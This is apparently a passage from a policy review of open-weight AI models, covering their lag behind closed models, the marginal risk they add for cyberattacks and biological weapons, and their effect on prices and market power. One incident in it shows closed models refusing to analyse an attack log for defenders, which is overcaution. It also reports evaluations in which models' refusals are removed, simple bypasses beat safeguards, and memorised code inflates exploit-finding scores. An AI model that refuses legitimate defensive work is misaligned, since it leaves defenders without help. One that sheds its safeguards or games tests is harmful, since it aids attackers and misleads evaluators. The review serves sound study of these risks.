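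Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* plausibly combines these explanations. The venture capital firm credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers and strong base models, and argues that distillation makes the expensive last part of catching up cheaper. If that is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag, but not to the several years it once was. A larger difference in computing power could also lengthen it. Epoch AI expects American data centres to grow quickly while export controls limit Chinese developers' supply of chips, and quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying the gap between the two countries may be widening.

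### Models that developers hold back

Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had that model, or a stronger one, for months by then. Epoch AI and Raschka both note this limitation. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about four months behind what Anthropic had internally, instead of two.

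The public lag is the more useful figure for pricing, because customers cannot buy a model that its developer keeps private. The relevant period for security starts when defenders get access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected security teams before any comparable model was public, and those teams found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A developer that keeps a model entirely private may have a longer lead, but outside defenders get no extra time to use the model.

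## Whether releasing weights adds to misuse

The capability lag shows when a dangerous ability reaches anyone who can download a model, but not how much harm people then do with it. A fraudster who already has software for writing scam emails gains little from a second program that does the same job. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools.

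### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure based on the threat modelling that computer security teams use. Most of the group were academics, but some worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They ask anyone assessing a release to work through six steps:

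1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning what those people can already do without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against any added risk, including by using AI.
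6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how quickly models will improve.

The fourth step depends on what the analyst compares the release with. A model that gives facts about a virus adds nothing if Wikipedia gives the same facts. An analyst can also compare publishing the weights with offering the same model through an API, but then has to check how well the API's safeguards work.

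Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues that argued for restricting highly capable models. Kapoor's group said that none of the six, on its own, showed that open models had increased the risk, but did not call the studies wrong.

They then analyzed two threats themselves. They found that open image models added considerable risk in the first, sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older methods to produce more than 100,000 of them. But people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, after which anyone can use it without skill, sometimes on a phone. Several incidents had already harmed real people, and nobody could withdraw the models.

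In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a low marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for the job, defenders could use AI too, and there was no confirmed case of attackers using open models this way. Models have since become far better at attacking software, so the estimate needs updating.

### What happens to the safeguards

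| Safeguard | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Screening requests and closing accounts | None on people who run their own copy, though an inference provider can do its own screening |
| Reserving sensitive functions for verified users | Works only on the developer's own service |
| Trained refusals | Present in every copy, but users can remove them |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Lasts longest, though users may be able to supply the material themselves |

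Trained refusals stop a casual user more often than a determined one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its staff trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as the original on general tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This result supports the advice of Zhipu and Concordia AI to test a model after fine-tuning.

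Inference providers, the companies that host models, could replace some of the lost safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these companies know which model they are running, so a developer could arrange monitoring with them. This would catch some misuse of the largest models, because few people own a server that can run one, but it would miss someone who rents an empty server and installs the model privately.

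### Cyberattacks

In the cyber case, the threat is a criminal group that uses a downloaded model to find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Such groups could already get help from AI before the strong open-weight models of 2026. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, criminals sell each other malicious language models, prompts that get past safeguards, and stolen API keys. An analyst at Halcyon, an anti-ransomware company, told Axios that attackers could now build their own versions of those tools from GLM-5.2. For criminals who already buy such tools, the release mainly saves money and trouble.

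The main defences are layers of security, rewards for people who report flaws and, with closed models, the developer's ability to spot attackers and ban their accounts. Safeguards on closed models also fail sometimes, as with the jailbreak that worried American officials in June.

Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 give some idea of what open-weight models add to misuse. SaferAI, a non-profit, set GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the model refused none of the tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, though it may be harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

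GLM-5.3 is a greater concern because it can do things that earlier downloadable models could not. The baseline for its marginal risk should be Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already published and CAISI found stronger than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits. K3 never fully exploited the known flaws in Chrome, while GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

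In Anthropic's September report, Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests. These worked 64% to 100% of the time, but never against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they also expected it to help defenders. Anthropic sells Claude, so outsiders should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it. The bypass rate matters mostly for unskilled attackers, since skilled ones can remove the refusals altogether.

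Irregular, an AI security company, ran a harder test on the published weights. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 simulated attacks, based partly on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once each. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated several machines and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

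Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorized from training contributed to the answer. A model can spot a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it memorized, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models also do this, so their scores have the same problem.

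Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a current product, the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of each security fix before the update reaches users, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six recent releases. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. The computing cost about $1,000.

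Attackers knew about this weakness long before AI, and the strongest closed models can probably exploit it too. GLM-5.3 makes exploiting it affordable for small groups, who can use the model without any provider seeing what they do. This is probably the best evidence that an open release has added to cyber risk, although it comes from an experiment rather than a crime.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

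There is much less evidence from real attacks. Security researchers at Dream found that someone had used "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An agent is a program that gives a model tools and carries out its decisions. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attackers may not have used open weights.

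Criminals are interested in open models. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. But he added that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found was still poor, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. He was speaking before the release of GLM-5.3, which can do more of the work by itself.

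Confirmed cases are also scarce partly because misuse of open weights is harder to detect. OpenAI can study the account of someone who used ChatGPT in an attack, but when an attacker runs a model privately, investigators have to infer which model it was from the traces it left. Even Hugging Face did not know at first that OpenAI's models had driven the attack on its systems. Published lists of incidents therefore probably undercount misuse of open weights relative to misuse of closed models.

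### Gains for defenders

The same break-in is the best-documented example of an open-weight model helping defenders. An attacker had uploaded a dataset that ran commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, stolen credentials and moved through several internal systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the attack took hours, while a skilled person would have needed weeks. AI helped Hugging Face notice the attack by sorting urgent security signals from routine ones. After closed models refused to analyse the log, Hugging Face's staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours, and they estimated that it would usually take days.

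GLM-5.2 was useful here because it does not refuse requests that contain attack code, whether they come from an investigator or an attacker. SaferAI's results were worrying for the same reason.

David Sacks drew a broader conclusion from the incident, writing that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American companies had no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This is an argument about marginal risk, since restricting one model achieves little if attackers can download another that is just as good. It holds for tasks that GLM-5.2 already does well, but not for the strongest closed models, which AISI found to be 4 to 7 months ahead in cyber ability.

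Zhipu says GLM-5.3 also helps defenders. It reported using the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. These efforts help if the maintainers fix the flaws, but Zhipu could have provided the same help without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

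Releasing the weights helps defenders most when they cannot send data to an outside company, when closed models refuse legitimate work, or when they cannot join a closed developer's programme for trusted users. A small software project may not be able to join such a programme. Even with a model, it needs someone with time to check the findings, and a single unfixed flaw is enough for an attacker.

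Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. The first assumption has roughly held so far because closed developers have given defenders early access to their strongest models. How much defenders invest in using the tools varies widely between organisations.

### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

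In mid-August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reported that Zhipu wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Zhipu had trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Zhipu tested on ExploitBench, which involves turning flaws into working attacks, only those two did better.

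A small group of partners received access first. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu would open the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme similar to Anthropic's arrangements for Mythos Preview. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Wagner was not a neutral judge, because Concordia helped Zhipu write its risk framework, but the delay was a clear change from GLM-5.2.

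Zhipu then published the weights before the end of the month, after which the limits on sensitive functions applied only to people using Zhipu's own service. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations that want their strongest models for security work to register, and this requirement has no end date, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Zhipu's two-week delay gave the partners time to search important software and report what they found, but it left maintainers little time to write fixes and most users even less time to install them. Defenders got a larger head start from Anthropic, which had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3's weights became public. The strengthened safeguards also seem to have achieved little, since simple techniques bypassed them in Anthropic's tests a month later. The delay is more valuable as a precedent, because a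 developer that has once delayed a release for safety can do so for longer next time.

### Biological weapons

The biological threat usually considered is a person or small group with limited training who uses a model to make a known pathogen. Much of the relevant information was already online in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to this information compared with a web search. They also doubted that information was the main obstacle. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and intervening at those later stages may be more effective.

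OpenAI's gpt-oss study is among the most careful attempts to gather evidence of added risk, the fourth step of the framework. Wallace and colleagues played the part of an attacker with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of up to several million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it further on biology and improved its use of a web browser, then compared the result with OpenAI's closed o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

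On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The altered model did about as well as o3 on these and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but did not greatly advance what was available, and OpenAI released it.

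They ran a similar experiment on hacking, but it barely improved the model. No version completed any of the simulated networks without hints. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention by doing so on a live system.

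OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had some interest in a reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might make the model more dangerous than they did. They also tested it on harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon, since nobody can safely test the whole process.

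They warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because each release in a series could add little risk to the one before and the last could still be very dangerous. For example, if each of ten releases increases the harm an attacker could do by 5%, the total increase is about 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. A developer should therefore also ask how dangerous its model would be if no other open-weight model existed.

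This warning is more pressing now than in 2025. OpenAI had treated one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" biological capability, its term for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. GLM-5.2 came out 11 months later and scored nearly as high on SaferAI's biology tasks as closed models much newer than ChatGPT Agent. The best open-weight models have therefore probably passed the level that gpt-oss failed to reach, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about them. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models in its comparison.

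### Why software and biology differ

In software, an attacker and a defender can use the same model to look for the same flaw. If the defender finds it first, one fix can protect millions of machines at almost no cost per copy. The defender also knows the system better and can test the code as much as it likes before publishing it. A widely available model may therefore make software safer in the long run, even if it causes more attacks while people fix old flaws.

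The Firefox experiment shows the limits of this advantage. Attackers can learn where to look from a published fix, so they benefit from any delay before users install it. Mozilla could shorten the delay by sending out updates when it publishes the code. Many other systems, such as medical devices and factory controllers, run for years without updates because their owners can't easily switch them off or test a new version.

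As Amodei argued, defenders against a biological attack would still have to test and make a vaccine, which is slow, even if they had the same model as the attacker. But a biological attack also takes physical work that a cyberattack does not, so fewer people could carry one out. The damage could be far greater, though, and defenders could not undo it with a software update.

Suppose a release leads to 100 additional cyberattacks a year that cost $10 million each, or $1 billion in total. If the same release also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the expected annual loss from pandemics is $10 billion. The biological risk is ten times larger, yet there is a 99% chance that no such pandemic occurs in the first ten years. A lack of incidents is therefore much weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cybersecurity, where attacks are common enough to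 count.

### Making released models safer

Developers could reduce biological risk by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the filtering did not noticeably weaken their other abilities.

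According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that took part, filtering has an advantage over refusals because refusals only suppress knowledge that the model still has, so someone with the weights may be able to recover it. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and an attacker with more data and money could train them for longer. Casper therefore went a little too far when he told the University of Oxford that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts to train it further.

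Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training and filtered out hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with the closed o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. A developer would probably have to remove dangerous material much more thoroughly and check that it had not removed too much ordinary science.

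Public research on filtering training data is rare because training models from scratch is expensive, according to Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI. She told Fortune (2025) that large companies could afford to filter but reveal little about whether they do, partly for competitive and copyright reasons. Outsiders can test an open-weight model for dangerous knowledge, but they cannot tell from a developer's general statement how carefully it filtered the data.

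Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers and other legitimate users need. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but this would be very expensive for a large model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that needs only one round of training. It adds a separate module for each dangerous subject. Training on virology text, for example, adjusts only the virology module. The developer can remove that module before publishing the weights and keep the full version for vetted laboratories.

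AE Studio, which led the research, says that without the module the model behaved as if it had never learned the subject, even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. Judd Rosenblatt, who made the statement, runs AE Studio and is also president of the AI Alignment Foundation, which Roland and colleagues name as the project's funder. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is 560 times as large. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and is not sure it will ever use the method in its products.

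Both methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. Facts about dangerous pathogens are fairly specialised, so a developer can remove many of them without making the model worse at most jobs. Hacking, however, draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks usually because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and stopping too early. As developers make their models better at long programming tasks, they will fix these weaknesses for attackers as well, even if they remove every text about hacking from the training data.

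## Whether open weights spread power and lower prices

Supporters of open weights weigh the added risk of misuse against the benefits of a more competitive AI industry. They claim that open weights lower prices, increase the number of suppliers, give users more control over the AI they rely on, and reduce the political power of a few firms. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a company that moves to a cheap open-weight model saves money but may still depend on a single developer for the next version.

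### The $24.8 billion estimate

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) is the fullest study of prices. It uses daily records from the routing service OpenRouter for May to September 2025. Frank Nagle also co-wrote the $8.8 trillion estimate of the value of open-source software, and he is chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter.

Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23, or 87% less, for open-weight ones. Yet the open-weight models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a science test.

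Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price difference to competition between hosts. Sixteen inference providers offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Customers could buy Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, but all five charged the same price, which suggests Anthropic set it. Open-weight models with more providers tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Nagle and Yue did not measure what each model cost to run, so part of the difference may come from closed models needing more computing.

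Nagle and Yue found that many closed models in use had a cheaper open-weight rival that scored higher on a standard test. Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on two tests at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. If everyone had switched in such cases, they estimate that total spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how the replacement was chosen, with a median of 70.6%.

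Nagle and Yue then scaled this result up to the whole market. Menlo Ventures had surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies and put the market at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth, which gave $35.1 billion for the full year and savings of 70.6% of that, or $24.8 billion. Two other ways of sizing the market gave savings of $30.2 billion and $42.6 billion.

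The small sample makes all these totals uncertain. Nagle and Yue say OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, but by their own figures it handled $182 million out of $35.1 billion, or about half a percent. Its customers were also unusual. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic took about 62% of the revenue on OpenRouter and OpenAI about 8%. Menlo Ventures put their shares of the enterprise market at 32% and 25% in mid-2025, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

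Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter attracts people who are willing to try open-weight models, so customers elsewhere are probably missing even larger savings. But big customers who buy directly from a developer may get discounts, which would reduce their savings. The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching and assumes that a model with a higher test score is better for the customer's work. Some customers could have saved as much by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Most of the $24.8 billion would come out of closed developers' revenue, which they need to train their next models.

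The study also estimated that open-weight models were already saving their users $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, compared with paying for closed models that were at least as good. That is at most about a twentieth of the larger estimate, partly because few people used open-weight models in 2025 and partly because closed developers also sold cheap models.

### Use and spending in 2026

Customers have since moved quickly to open-weight models, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) and monthly reports from Vercel, a cloud company with a similar service. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the months to July, and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives the August figures.

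| Service | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 73% to 78% | Just over 25% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 9% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

By October the share of tokens on Vercel had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Both companies make it easy to switch models, so their customers probably switch more than most. The share at Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, was lower but rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026).

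A minority of heavy users may account for much of the growth. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, but such models handled 29% of all tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

Open-weight models can process most of the tokens and still bring in little revenue because their tokens are so cheap. On Vercel in August, they processed 56% of tokens but received 14% of spending, while closed models processed 44% and received 86%. Closed models cost nearly eight times as much per token on average.

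AI agents widen the gap between use and revenue. An agent fixing a program resends its instructions, the files and its earlier results to the model at every step, so the model may process the same text a hundred times. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Providers store text they have recently processed and charge about an eighth of the usual input price to reuse it. In November agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but 54% of spending.

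Token count is therefore a poor measure of how much work a model does. The price difference is also smaller per finished task than per token. In AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much per task as Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of the market is also outside these services. Spending on OpenRouter grew about ninefold in a year, which would bring it to roughly $1.6 billion. *Kimi*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, cites a reported $47 billion a year for Anthropic alone. The figures also exclude companies that run downloaded weights on their own servers.

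### How far open weights have lowered prices

The average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 per million paid tokens in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, 33% to the reuse of stored text, and 16% to a higher proportion of input tokens. Open weights therefore made a large difference, but most of the fall had other causes.

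There is less evidence that open weights have forced closed developers to cut the prices of their best models. Vercel's average price fell 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept using the same mix of models. Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers, up from 3.4 times in June. Closed developers also compete with cheaper models. OpenAI's average price on Vercel fell 42% in July because most of its new traffic went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model.

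Open-weight models are not always cheap. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, but customers still bought them. Their developers, Moonshot and Zhipu, accounted for more than 90% of the July growth in open-weight models' share of spending. Customers will evidently pay more for an open-weight model that can do harder work.

### Why customers keep paying for closed models

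In 2025, open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores. Nagle and Yue listed possible reasons but could not separate their effects. The 2026 figures help rule out some of these reasons.

Habit is a much less convincing explanation now than it was in 2025, when Menlo Ventures found that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel data that put the half-life of a model at six weeks. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, its daily traffic soon recovered to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before. Those teams cannot have chosen it out of habit, though some may have been loyal to Anthropic.

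Switching costs cannot explain much on Vercel, where changing models takes one line of code and Anthropic still collected 65% of spending in July. They probably matter more in large companies. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle told Eastwood that companies build a whole system around a closed model, which makes moving costly in the short run even if it saves money later. A bank that changes models may have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and get new approval from its compliance staff. This may be one reason open-weight models have a smaller share on Databricks. But that share quadrupled in four months, so many companies evidently found the costs manageable.

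Reliability is the best-supported explanation. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, so the scores in Nagle and Yue's study probably overstated their ability. A small difference in reliability can also justify a large difference in price. Suppose an open-weight model costs $1 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed one costs $6 and succeeds 90% of the time. If each failure costs $60 in employee time to fix, the average total cost per task is $13 with the open-weight model and $12 with the closed one. If each failure costs only $20, the open-weight model is cheaper, at $5 against $8.

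DeepSeek's models processed nearly a third of the tokens used for coding on Vercel in July, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the money spent. Customers apparently send simple work to cheap models and pay more for work where mistakes would be more serious.

Cautious buyers may care about liability, since an established company can offer legal recourse when something goes wrong. But a large cloud company can offer the same for an open-weight model it hosts. Nagle compares this with Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux. Nagle and Yue also met companies that wrongly believed using an open model would expose their private data to competitors.

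Wing VC suggests that the products around a model, with their memory, tools and distribution, now matter more than the model itself. This is plausible for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which Nagle and Yue left out. It explains closed models' share of spending on OpenRouter or Vercel less well, because customers there mostly buy access to the model and supply the rest of the product themselves.

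### Who gains when models are cheap

Open weights have increased the number of companies that run models. OpenRouter listed 131 inference providers in 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. This growth weakens the concern in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that users of open models relied on a small number of hosts. But the new hosts mostly run models from a few developers, so customers can choose among many more hosts than developers.

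Every host also has to pay for computing. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives the example of a host that spends 50 cents to generate tokens that sell for $1. Much of that money goes to chip makers and to the cloud companies that rent out chips, as Widder, Whittaker and West's argument about computing power would suggest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips.

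*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), by Kristian Stout, who writes on law and economics, describes a similar shift in earlier software. Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and profits moved to the businesses built around it, such as Android and cloud computing. *America Should Out-Open China*, a newsletter from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, makes the same point about the internet, whose open protocols helped produce some of the most valuable companies in history.

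Both tell this history to show that free technology is good for business, but it also shows that free technology can leave power concentrated. Google controls much of what happens on Android phones even though Android is built on Linux, which is free, and a few companies dominate cloud computing. Cheap models could similarly strengthen the companies that own data centres, popular apps or large collections of customer data.

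Users gain control mainly when they run the weights themselves or can easily change hosts. A customer who uses DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter can switch to another host if one raises its price or closes the account, but has less control than Hokkaido University Hospital has over the model it runs on its own machine.

The effect of open weights on political power is harder to judge. They weaken a company's ability to decide alone who may use AI and for what, at least for abilities that open-weight models have. They also make it harder for a government to control AI through a few companies. In an Interconnects interview about government pressure on AI companies, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, guessed that this pressure would be "profoundly good" for open weights in the long run. But a few organizations still control the most capable systems. If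 political power comes mainly from having the best military, cyber or research systems, cheap access to models a few months older will not spread it very far.

### Dependence on Chinese models

Chinese developers have gained the most from the growth in open-weight use. According to 凤凰网科技, seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and together they account for 83% of open-weight tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Vercel's July figures for open weights include only four developers, all Chinese.

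Republican chairs of two House committees have called American companies' use of these models a security risk. How much a company depends on China varies with how it uses a model. A company that uses DeepSeek's own API sends its data to a Chinese firm that can cut off its access. Running the same weights on an American server avoids both problems, though Nagle and Yue found that companies often confuse the two arrangements. Even then, the company has to trust that the weights contain no hidden behaviour.

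American companies also depend on Chinese developers for the next model, which matters more when customers replace models every few weeks. If Moonshot and the other Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, American companies could switch to Amazon's Ergo, which is roughly four months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, or pay more for closed models. Both options have real drawbacks, but they limit how much pressure China could apply by withholding new weights.

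Interconnects' *Kimi K3* predicts that China's economic planners will let companies win users first and earn profits later, as they did with cars and solar panels. Stout doubts that companies could use this strategy to drive out competitors and then raise prices, because a developer that gives its models away has no clear way to recover the losses. Users would still have the old weights, and any host could keep selling access to them cheaply. The strategy is more plausible if Chinese developers close their later models after foreign customers have built products around Chinese tools and services.

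Poorer countries have fewer alternatives, and Nagle expects them to turn to open models. Nagle warns that American influence may shrink if only China supplies those models, as it has where China paid for infrastructure in Africa and Asia. The June order against Anthropic also gives these countries reason to worry about relying on American models. Coin Center describes a diplomatic cable, which Reuters published, in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told diplomats to play down fears of AI "kill switches".

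Downloaded Chinese weights have no kill switch, but Coin Center worries that they will carry the Communist Party's values. A country with enough skilled people could fine-tune a model to change some of its answers, but many poorer countries would struggle to find the people and the chips. A country using these models would also depend on the United States or China for chips. Stout thinks a world that runs on Chinese hardware and software is a greater long-term danger to the United States than lower profits for American chip makers.

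### Whether free models end in state provision

Ball sees a different danger, that cheap models will lead private companies to stop paying for new ones. He made this argument on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced. He works on strategy at OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, but he wrote that he might be fine with open weights at K3's level of risk.

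In a June essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball had written that developers have only a few months after releasing a model to recover their costs before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He argues that good open-weight models make that period less profitable, so investors have less reason to pay for new data centres and training. If open-weight models came to dominate, Ball thinks one probable outcome would be "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure because no company can make money from it. As evidence, he wrote that while he was in government, people had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

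Stout replies that private companies can produce public goods in the economist's sense, meaning things anyone can use without using them up, and gives open-source software as an example. He also thinks Ball's position contradicts itself. If customers value the most advanced models, they will keep paying for them despite free alternatives, and if they don't, the extra ability was not worth the price.

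This reply overlooks timing. A customer may value the best model highly and still wait two months for a cheaper open-weight one. Each customer who waits saves money, but if enough of them wait, nobody pays for the model that open-weight developers are trying to match. Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if those developers rely heavily on distillation, closed developers are paying part of the cost of building open-weight models.

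Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center objected that nobody called Linux communist. Ball answered that advanced AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. Coin Center responded that the internet also needed huge investments in cables and data centres, and that investors will find other ways to pay for training if selling tokens no longer covers it. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer cannot charge everyone who runs its published weights the way a cable owner can charge everyone who uses the cable. But companies that sell chips or cloud services may train models to increase demand for those products, as Nvidia and Amazon already do.

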